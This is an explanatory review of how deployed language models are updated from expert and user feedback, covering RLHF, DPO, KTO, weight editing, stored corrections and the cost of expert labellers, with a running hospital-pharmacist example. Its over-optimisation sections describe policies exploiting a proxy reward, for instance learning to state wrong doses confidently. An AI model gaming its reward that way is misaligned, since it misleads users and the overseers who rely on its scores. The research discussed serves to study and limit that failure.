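# Learning from expert and user feedback to update deployed AI models

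## What it means for a deployed model to learn from feedback

Learning from feedback means changing an AI model in response to what people say or do about its answers. Feedback is any signal from a person about an output, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, a correction, an edit or a written rule. A deployed model, meaning one already in use, receives feedback all the time because people ask it questions its developers did not foresee and find mistakes that testing missed. The best-known method for training on this feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces RLHF to two 2011 papers on inferring a machine's goal from people's choices between behaviours, so that nobody had to write the goal as a formula. Researchers applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games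 before applying it to language models.

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about medication. For one patient, it proposes 1 gram of an antibiotic every eight hours. The pharmacist on duty replies that the interval should be twelve hours because the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. The hospital now has expert feedback. An expert here is someone with trained judgement in the subject of the answer, who need not know anything about machine learning.

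*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came close to this at a hospital in Shanghai. An open language model installed on the hospital's internal network screened 213 outpatient prescriptions for problems, and two pharmacists accepted or overrode each of its alerts. The system logged these decisions but did not learn from them, and the paper leaves that step to future work.

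### From an answer to a new release

The feedback loop starts with the model's answer, and someone has to decide what the software may do with that answer without human approval. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 clinical review, recommends sending every alert to a clinician and never letting the software change a medication. This safety rule also produces feedback, since a qualified person reacts to each alert.

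The next step is to record the reaction, which means deciding what to keep. The pharmacist's remark contains a verdict (wrong), a correction (twelve hours) and a reason (the kidneys), but a thumbs-down button records only the verdict. Losing the rest matters a good deal here, because the assistant may never have seen the kidney results. The Shanghai system, for example, had no access to kidney function, allergies or earlier medication. If the record shows only that "every eight hours" was wrong, training may teach the model to avoid a dose that is right for most patients.

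The developer then chooses which part of the system to update. One option is to change the reference material the assistant looks up. The Shanghai system drew on 583 entries from drug package inserts, and staff could correct one by editing a single database record. The other main option is to retrain the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Retraining can extend a correction to answers nobody has corrected yet, which also makes its effects harder to predict.

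Someone must test the new version before release, and it matters who judges it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose judgements had trained it. A good result would show that the model fits those labellers' judgements, including any quirks, but not whether the judgements capture what one cares about. In Shanghai, two more senior pharmacists who had not seen the system's output supplied the standard of comparison. The last decision is who receives the new version and what result would make the hospital return to the old one. Once the new version is in use, people react to its answers, which provides new feedback.

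### Who gives the feedback

Paid annotators know the instructions that the developer has written for them. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for using them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, whose work was mostly reading prompts that customers had submitted and judging the model's answers. The contractors had to infer from the prompt alone what each customer had meant. An annotator wants to meet the client's standard, but that standard can be hard to convey. In the 2019 experiments, researchers choosing one answer out of four agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%. An annotator asked about the antibiotic would see two plausible doses and have no way to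 tell which was safe.

The pharmacist can tell whether the model's output is right because she knows the drug and can open the patient's record. But she wants a safe prescription and a shorter queue. A better model is at most a by-product, so she will probably leave a six-field feedback form empty.

Ordinary users know what they meant to ask and see what happens afterwards. A patient can say whether the assistant's explanation was clear, but usually not whether the dose was correct. Users also want their own problem solved, so much of their feedback is behaviour that someone else must interpret, such as rephrasing a question or abandoning a conversation. Interconnects' 2022 newsletter post *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* ranked paid, direct comment on outputs above users' interaction with a live product for quality, but below it for quantity. This ranking is a practitioner's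 rough judgement, not a measurement, and it doesn't list domain experts separately, though their feedback would presumably be among the scarcest.

### The standard pipeline

Most research on learning from feedback builds on or challenges one sequence of steps. Developers still use these steps as part of training language models; Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, teaches them alongside a newer method in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. InstructGPT shows the steps in their original form.

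OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that annotators had written for about 13,000 prompts. This produced the starting model, also called the reference model.

Annotators then produced preference labels, each recording which of two answers they judged better. To save time, they ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

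To get from choices to numbers, the pipeline relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the twelve-hour answer has a score of 2 and the eight-hour answer a score of 1. Then the probability that a judge prefers twelve hours is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap counts. A gap of 3 would give 0.95. The formula thus has a view of human error built into it: people sometimes pick the worse answer, they do so by chance, and they do so less often as the gap widens.

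The scores are hidden, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. For each label, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. With the scores above, a label in favour of twelve hours gives a loss of 0.31. A label in favour of eight hours gives a loss of 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the score gap is about 2.7 times as large. The loss and gradient are the same whether that second label corrects a mistaken reward model or comes from an annotator who clicked the wrong button.

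Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the model that produces the answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The reward model was trained on answers that the reference model tends to give, so its scores are less reliable for very different text.

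Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training labels had similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also note that a developer can repeat the comparisons and reinforcement learning with the newest policy, so the pipeline could be used to update a deployed model.

### Over-optimisation

The penalty guards against over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better answers. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, a stand-in for the judgement one cares about, and more computing does not remove the gap between the two. If annotators tend to prefer confident wording, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and a policy trained hard enough on those scores will learn to state wrong doses firmly.

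Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so their labels are simulated: a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

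$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The KL penalty turned out to be less of a cure than its place in the objective suggests. At any given distance from the starting model the gold score was the same with or without it, so it worked much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

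How far a model can safely be optimised against a proxy depends on how many labels the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), again using simulated labels, finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, the largest set used in the paper, would raise the attainable gain by only about a quarter on this formula.

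### Training on the labels directly

The pipeline needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage that is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can drop both. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the question. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

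$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Over-optimisation still occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

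DPO still needs pairs of answers, and the pharmacist only marked one answer wrong. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, learns from yes-or-no marks on single answers, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. It makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the reference model. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO.

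DPO and KTO change how training uses a label, but neither checks whether the label is correct. KTO does filter out some wrong labels as a side effect, because its training signal fades for examples that contradict the policy very strongly, and some of those are mislabelled. But the signal also fades for examples that are correctly labelled and hard to learn. A pharmacist's correction of the model's confident mistake could easily be one of them.

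### Two assumptions

All of these methods depend on a large supply of good labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely improved on chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. In Shanghai, pharmacists spent a little over a minute on each of 213 prescriptions, which produced 77 alerts and so 77 decisions. At that rate, 2,000 decisions would take about 5,500 prescriptions and 100 hours of pharmacists' time. This estimate, for one narrow task in one hospital, is rough because accepting an alert is not the same as comparing two answers.

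They also assume that a label is correct apart from random errors. Kaufmann and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they limit their survey to methods where "human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective". The assumption does little harm if the errors are random, because Aouad and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry noise leaves the form of their law unchanged. Their proof does not cover errors biased in one direction or methods that trust some sources more than others.

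The Shanghai pharmacists overrode only 1 of 62 justified alerts but accepted 5 of the 15 false ones, which suggests that they tended to go along with the machine, though the numbers are small and both pharmacists were junior. When the expert panel reviewed disputed prescriptions again, this time knowing what had been flagged, it decided that three it had passed as appropriate were faulty. By Liu and colleagues' revised figures, only two of the five acceptances were mistakes, because the reference standard had been wrong about the other three.

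## Where feedback can enter a model: data, objective, weights or memory

After a correction is recorded, someone must still decide what to change. The pharmacist's remark about the twelve-hour interval could become a new training example, a penalty in the training objective, a change to particular weights or a note that the assistant looks up next time. These options differ in how widely the correction applies, what other behavior it disrupts and how easily the hospital can undo it if the pharmacist was wrong.

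### Six kinds of update

*Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) reviews how doctors, lawyers, officials and other non-technical experts can influence a model. Its taxonomy separates domain feedback, which is a general statement about how the model should behave, from observation feedback, which concerns particular cases. The practitioner who builds and maintains the model can turn either kind into a change to the dataset, the loss function or the parameter space (the set of models that training can produce). The table gives an example of each combination.

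| What changes | Domain feedback | Observation feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | An expert says that rotating an image should not alter the prediction. The practitioner adds rotated copies of the images. | An expert labels cases on which the model is uncertain. The practitioner adds them to the training data. |
| Loss function | An expert asks for fairer results across demographic groups. The practitioner adds a penalty for unfair ones. | An expert says which cases would be the most costly to get wrong. The practitioner gives errors on them more weight. |
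| Parameter space | An expert changes the coefficients of a simple, readable model by hand. | An expert supplies a measurement that the cases lacked. The new model has an extra input and a parameter for it. |

The pharmacist's remark fits either column because it marks one answer for one patient as wrong and also implies a rule for every patient whose kidneys work poorly. Chen and colleagues let the practitioner decide which reading to use.

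They use one request to illustrate all three kinds of update. A public official wants a model that evaluates project proposals to assign a higher chance of funding as the population increases. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. In a simple model, the probability of funding might be $\sigma(w \cdot \text{population} + \dots)$, where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley-Terry model and the dots stand for everything else about the proposal. The official's rule then means that $w$ must not be negative.

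The practitioner can apply the rule through the dataset by adding examples that obey it, such as two proposals that differ only in population, with the larger one funded, or by removing examples that break it. Retraining will then tend to produce a positive $w$, though enough contrary examples could still make it negative. The practitioner can instead add a term to the loss function, such as $\lambda \max(0, -w)$, which is zero while $w$ is positive and grows as $w$ becomes more negative. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the data the practitioner will give up for the rule. A third option is to restrict the parameter space so that training chooses only among models with $w \ge 0$, which ensures that the model follows the rule whatever the data.

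The three updates look interchangeable if the official is right. If past decisions show that smaller communities had the better claims, the data can outweigh the official's feedback under the first update but not under the third, where the only sign of the conflict would be a fitted $w$ of exactly zero. By choosing an update, the practitioner therefore also chooses how much authority to give the feedback.

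Chen and colleagues limit their taxonomy to supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with known answers. They exclude reinforcement learning, and therefore the last stage of the standard pipeline. They assume that a practitioner translates the expert's remark into an update, but leave open how to translate it and which update to prefer. Many of the methods they cite never involved a non-technical expert. They also do not pursue the case where the expert says nobody should use a model for this purpose.

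### Three places to put the pharmacist's correction

With a language model, the hospital has an option that the taxonomy does not list. It can change the text that the model reads along with each question, without changing the dataset, the objective or the weights. A developer who has the pharmacist's correction would therefore usually choose among fine-tuning the model, editing one fact in its weights and storing the correction outside the weights.

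Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. The developer might write a dozen questions about the antibiotic, some for patients with healthy kidneys and some for the rest, and training would shift the weights in small steps until the right answers became more likely. To reduce computation, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. The correction is spread across all the weights that training changed, mixed with the effects of the other examples in the same batch.

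Editing replaces that gradual process with one calculated change. ROME, an early and much-studied method, treats a weight matrix $W$ inside the model as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$ that represents the subject, such as the antibiotic, goes in, and a vector that carries facts about the subject comes out. The developer finds an output $v_*$ that would make the model state the new fact and then changes the matrix to

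$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces at the same place, and its inverse turns the change towards directions that seldom occur in other text. In principle, the edit changes the model's answer about one subject and little else.

This form suits a fact such as the name of a company's chief executive. The pharmacist's correction applies only to patients with reduced kidney function. An edit that set the antibiotic's interval to twelve hours without that condition would also affect patients with healthy kidneys, who would receive 2 grams a day instead of 3.

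The third option is to store the correction and retrieve it when it is relevant. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-3 without changing its weights. The software kept a table that paired each question GPT-3 had misunderstood with the user's clarification. When a new question was similar enough to a stored one, the software added the stored clarification to the prompt. GPT-3 also had to state its interpretation of the question, so a user could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the answer.

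The users in these experiments were simulated, and their clarifications were always right. On questions about words, such as requests for a synonym, the share of questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with the most recent clarifications, relevant or not, raised it to only 80%. The gains were smaller on moral judgements, where accuracy rose from 34% to 45% in the harder of two tests. The right record is harder to find for these because two situations can fall under the same principle but share almost no words, such as falsifying a time sheet and lying to one's parents about a party.

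Storage is the fastest of the three, since a correction can affect the next question. The other two take longer because of testing. A change to the weights can alter any answer, so the hospital would have to check the whole assistant again, whereas with a stored correction it can concentrate on the questions that retrieve it. Computing time is rarely the cause of the delay. In a 2026 comparison described in the next paragraphs, even the slowest methods needed at most a few minutes per update.

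### How far a medical update spreads

In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) added the same medical updates to models by all three routes. The updates were 283 findings on cancer treatments published from 2025 onward, which the models had probably not seen in training. Each finding stated that one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another for a given condition. The researchers added the findings in 48 weekly batches to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

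They then asked the question from the update again, reworded it, and swapped the two treatments. They also asked for a treatment recommendation without mentioning the comparison, which is closest to how a doctor would use the hospital's assistant. Separate tests covered unrelated cancer facts and general abilities. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, averaged over the five models. The last column shows the percentage of general competence that the model lost.

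| Method | Same question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Recommendation | Unrelated cancer facts | Competence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (SEEKR) | +64 | +51 | +27 | 0 | −4 | 3.5% |
| Weight editing (MEMIT) | +21 | +12 | −5 | −19 | −27 | 35.5% |
| Stored facts added to the prompt (IKE) | +51 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0% |
| Keyword search of study abstracts (BM25) | +11 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
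| Researchers supply the correct fact | +60 | +53 | +16 | +34 | not reported | not reported |

SEEKR repeats some earlier examples while training on new ones, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. Of the methods in the first four rows, fine-tuning spread the update furthest, but the update didn't reach the recommendations. Fine-tuning also partly overwrote earlier updates, which had lost 15 to 27 points of their gain, depending on the model, by the time later batches had arrived. Almost all the damage to unrelated facts was in one medical model, which lost 21 points while the other four barely changed. Thede and colleagues also tried DPO, which added facts less effectively than ordinary training on the right answers.

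The stored facts, by contrast, disturbed nothing, but they worked only when someone repeated the question in its original words. That would make the pharmacist's correction nearly useless, because the next doctor will describe a different patient in different words.

The last row suggests that the problem was the search, which usually failed to find the correct fact. When the researchers placed that fact in the prompt themselves, even the recommendations improved by 34 points, so the models could use the information once they had it. Keyword search placed the right study among its top three results for 40% of the original questions and for essentially none of the requests for a recommendation, because those requests did not name the treatments in the study.

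The study used small models, and its updates compare treatments rather than set doses. GPT-4o scored the recommendations for consistency with the finding, not for safety. Larger models may search better and make better use of what they find. Still, the study is a reason to test any stored correction on questions that the correction's author did not write.

### Side effects of editing the weights

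MEMIT did worst in the table on almost everything except the original question, and other recent studies also find that edits damage the rest of the model, sometimes after a single edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, reproduces an earlier finding that ROME can wreck a model when the subject is a single token (a word or piece of a word) at the very start of the prompt. This can happen because the change to $W$ in the formula above becomes enormous when the denominator is close to zero. In the case examined with the tool, both the denominator and the change to $W$ were outside their normal range by a factor of about a thousand.

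More often the damage builds up over many edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that 100 edits with either AnyEdit or RECT brought a 7-billion-parameter model's scores close to zero on three standard language tests. With a third editing method, MOSE, this took 500 edits. A busy hospital pharmacy could produce 100 corrections within weeks.

Researchers do not yet agree on why this happens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace it to the few directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. The model's general abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to directions in which the model's internal signals are very weak, where even a small local change is relatively large.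 The two explanations concern different parts of the model's arithmetic and could both be right.

Several groups say they have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that their remedy largely preserves general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits, and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) makes a similar claim for 10,000 simultaneous edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that with its method, perplexity, a measure of error on ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. All these results come from the methods' developers. AlphaEdit is a reason to wait for independent tests. Its developers designed it to keep edits from interfering with other knowledge, yet in Thede and colleagues' comparison it reduced the models' general competence by 79%, more than twice the loss from the older MEMIT. On this evidence, a hospital should not use weight editing for a steady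 stream of corrections.

### Agents that learn with frozen weights

Storage looks more promising in a July 2026 study that used larger models and let them write their own notes and searches. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on 97 requests from bank customers played by another language model. The agents' weights stayed frozen, and a program checked nearly every result by comparing the bank's database with the correct final state. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system used in the study.

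Every agent could search about 700 of the bank's policy documents and attempted each task four times. The baseline agent kept nothing between attempts. A second agent was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson in the memory. After a failure it could record only what to avoid, because it didn't know what would have worked. A third agent was also shown, after each failure, the full sequence of actions that would have solved the task. It turned this correction into a rule that described the customer's situation and then gave the right action.

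The open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues tested the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 only without memory and with corrections, and its success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The improvement appeared between attempts, as expected if the memory caused it. On the first attempt, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. By the fourth, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections, while its results without memory stayed flat.

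Corrections made the most difference on hard tasks. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts. A verdict rules out only one of many courses of action, so the agent still has to find the right one by chance. But the gains from corrections were less stable. After a success, the agent with corrections succeeded again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent with verdicts. This is probably because corrections helped the agent solve harder tasks, which it is more likely to fail again.

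The memory also helped a different model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, well above its success rate with its own rules. This is useful for a hospital that expects to replace its model every year or so, because it can transfer corrections kept in a separate store to the new model, which it cannot do with edits to the old model's weights.

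The study makes a good case that accurate corrections are enough for an agent to learn from, but it does not test noisy feedback, such as the corrections a hurried pharmacist might give. The benchmark's evaluator supplied every verdict and correction without error, and Tablan and colleagues say that noise is outside the paper's scope and a matter for other functions of Spark. They ran each condition once and used the same 97 tasks each time, so the results do not cover new kinds of request.

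Databricks, a data and software company, claims large gains from much less feedback in *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, a blog post about a feature of its own product. The product is an assistant that answers questions about a customer's documents. An expert comments on an answer in plain language, for example that the suggested function does not exist in PostgreSQL, the database the company's users prefer. The system stores the comment and retrieves it for related questions, though deciding which questions are related is a hard problem. It then applies the comment both when searching the documents and when writing the answer.

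Databricks, the vendor, reports that 32 comments raised the assistant's score for meeting experts' expectations from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions it had not seen. The test favours the product because Databricks wrote the comments itself from a set of defined expectations, and a language model then judged the answers against expectations of the same kind. The score would have risen just as much if those expectations had been mistaken.

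### When the stored correction is wrong

Suppose the pharmacist misreads a laboratory result. The patient's kidneys are healthy and the original eight-hour interval was right, but the pharmacist's correction says that the drug should always be given every twelve hours. The hospital stores the correction, and the assistant starts proposing too little of the antibiotic for other patients as well.

The pharmacist is unlikely to notice, because the assistant now gives the answer she expects. A colleague might, but twelve hours is a plausible interval and the proposal looks like any other. The pharmacists in Shanghai also let some of the software's mistakes pass. A patient's slow recovery is weak evidence of a mistake, since infections resist treatment for many reasons.

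Checking the correction against the package insert before storing it could catch this mistake. Similarly, Tablan and colleagues' agents give the bank's policy documents precedence over memory when the two conflict. The check fails where the documents don't cover the point, which is where corrections are most useful. It could also fail in a system like Databricks', where a stored comment changes the search, because a wrong comment might steer the search away from the page that would contradict it.

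Some of the instructions that make a memory reliable when feedback is perfect would protect an error when it is not. Tablan and colleagues have the agent label each rule that comes from a correction as verified, and forbid it to contradict such a rule, weaken it or add exceptions to it, though it may merge two verified rules for similar situations. If later experience conflicts with the rule, the agent has to save a separate note. After a failed attempt, the agent must also mark down any stored advice that supported what it did, which can lower that advice in later searches. This might eventually push a wrong rule far down the results, but only if the later verdicts come from someone other than the pharmacist who made the mistake, whose verdicts will confirm it. Neither this study nor Madaan and colleagues' earlier one tested what happens after a wrong correction.

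Once somebody has found the error, removing it from a store can be as simple as deleting a record. The hospital also needs to know who wrote the record, which case it was about, and which answers used it, because some patients will already have received the wrong dose. Deleting the record may not remove every trace of the error. Spark derives new rules from groups of similar ones, so a rule based partly on the pharmacist's mistake could remain after the original is deleted.

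Errors in the weights are harder to remove. A developer who kept a record of an edit can subtract it, but any later edits were calculated for a model that still contained it. Restoring a saved copy and repeating the good edits is cleaner. Adding a second edit to cancel the first would have its own side effects. Fine-tuning leaves no separate change to subtract, so the developer has to restore the previous release and train again without the bad example. Until then, the hospital must either keep the error or give up every other correction from the same batch.

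Madaan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by storing feedback in a memory between rounds of retraining, then using it as training data in the next round. They expected the rounds to be a week to several months apart. This would suit the hospital, since corrections would take effect at once and be easy to withdraw until the next round, when any uncaught error would go into the weights. A second pharmacist should therefore review the stored corrections before each round, while removing one still only means deleting a record.

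## What expert feedback costs and how to need less of it

Asking a second pharmacist to review every correction takes more time from experts who are already hard to find. Developers often find such experts through recruiters such as Mercor. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a September 2026 Swedish news report from Dagens PS. Foody has a business interest in describing these experts as scarce, but the work itself gives good reasons to expect a shortage.

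### Why expert judgement is expensive

Few people qualify for this work, as Mercor's August 2026 job listing *Pharmacist* illustrates. Applicants need a pharmacy licence or equivalent clinical experience, at least two years in the profession and weekly use of one particular drug database. The job is to check the model's finding against the patient's whole medication list, look for outdated laboratory results behind a wrong dose, and notice when a newer alert overrides the reference text. These checks can't be done at a glance, and they take longer as the answer gets longer.

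The listing also asks pharmacists to distinguish a drug that is permitted from one that is appropriate for the patient. Experts often make such judgements without being able to state the rule they used, so a developer cannot write the rule down and hire cheaper annotators to apply it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, quotes Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who works with Mercor, on the "gut feeling" that comes from sitting with patients. Mercor also hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write grading criteria for jokes. Foody told CNN that this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny.

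Expert judgements also go out of date. A reward model trained on last month's answers is trained only on the mistakes that last month's model made. The new model will make others, so a developer who wants to keep improving it has to go back to the experts. Dagens PS describes a mathematician who writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

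### What developers offer

Most published prices are rates in job advertisements. The table draws on Mercor's listing and three news reports: one from Dagens PS, Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (in Arabic, September 2026), and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from October 2026.

| Profession | Advertised rate per hour | Who states it |
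|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | $75–120 | Mercor, in its listing |
| Doctor | $110–250 | Mercor, reported by Dagens PS |
| Psychiatrist | up to $350 | Mercor, reported by Al Bayan |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Mercor, reported by Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | Recruiters, reported by Bloomberg and PYMNTS |
| Finance expert | $60–180 | Mercor, reported by Dagens PS |
| Management consultant or investment banker | $300–500 | Surge AI, reported by Al Bayan |
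| Chemist with an advanced degree | up to $200 | Alignerr, reported by Al Bayan |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Recruiters, reported by Bloomberg and PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | Recruiters, reported by Bloomberg and PYMNTS |
| Average AI trainer, expert or not | $31 | Mercor, from salary websites, reported by Dagens PS |

Pay for the same profession can vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertisements in the four weeks to 4 December 2026, gives a median rate of $180 for medicine and nursing at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For law, the medians range from $20 to $141. Some of this variation is because platforms hire in different countries.

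Even one company's advertised average pay varies over time. Mercor advertised $86 an hour on its website in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $111 in September, according to Dagens PS. Its home page showed $90 in mid-November. Workers can also earn less than the advertised rate because some of the work may be unpaid.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants experts to judge 100,000 answers, at 15 minutes each and $111 an hour. This would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full-time, and cost about $2.8 million. A method that needs a tenth as many judgements would reduce the cost to about $280,000.

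The bill would probably be higher, because the recruiter takes a share. Contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. At that ratio, the developer would pay $4.0 to $4.6 million for the 100,000 judgements. The hospital with the medication assistant, by contrast, already employs its pharmacists. At Mercor's rates for pharmacists, the 100 hours estimated earlier for 2,000 decisions would cost only $7,500 to $12,000, but the pharmacists would not be serving patients during those hours.

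Even with an unlimited budget, experts would be too slow to grade every output during reinforcement learning. In one of the experiments described next, the policy wrote 64 stories at every training step. An expert who needed 15 minutes per story would take 16 hours to grade them, and training runs for hundreds of steps, so a faster method has to do most of the scoring.

### Training a stand-in for the expert

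Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much a small amount of expert feedback can achieve if a model learns to grade as the expert does. A stronger language model took the place of the human expert throughout.

The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each answer it judged, then gave the answer a score out of 100. A copy of the small model acted as a grader and provided the proxy reward.

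Training followed a loop:

1. The policy trains on the proxy's scores.
2. Training stops at the point of over-optimisation, when the expert's scores start to fall.
3. The expert writes critiques of the policy's latest answers.
4. The developer uses these critiques to update the proxy, and training resumes.

Working out when to stop also takes expert time. In the experiments that updated the proxy by changing its prompt, Ye and Benton paused every 50 steps and had the expert grade about 100 answers. They checked so frequently because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

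To have a yardstick, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They then reported each cheaper method's result as a share of that gain,

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}},$$

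where each $S$ is an average score from the expert. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points. The table gives the share recovered and how many times fewer expert samples each method used than direct training did.

| How the proxy used the expert's feedback | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all; it only had the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
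| A rubric based on the critiques, added to its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of critiques and scores | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a larger set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

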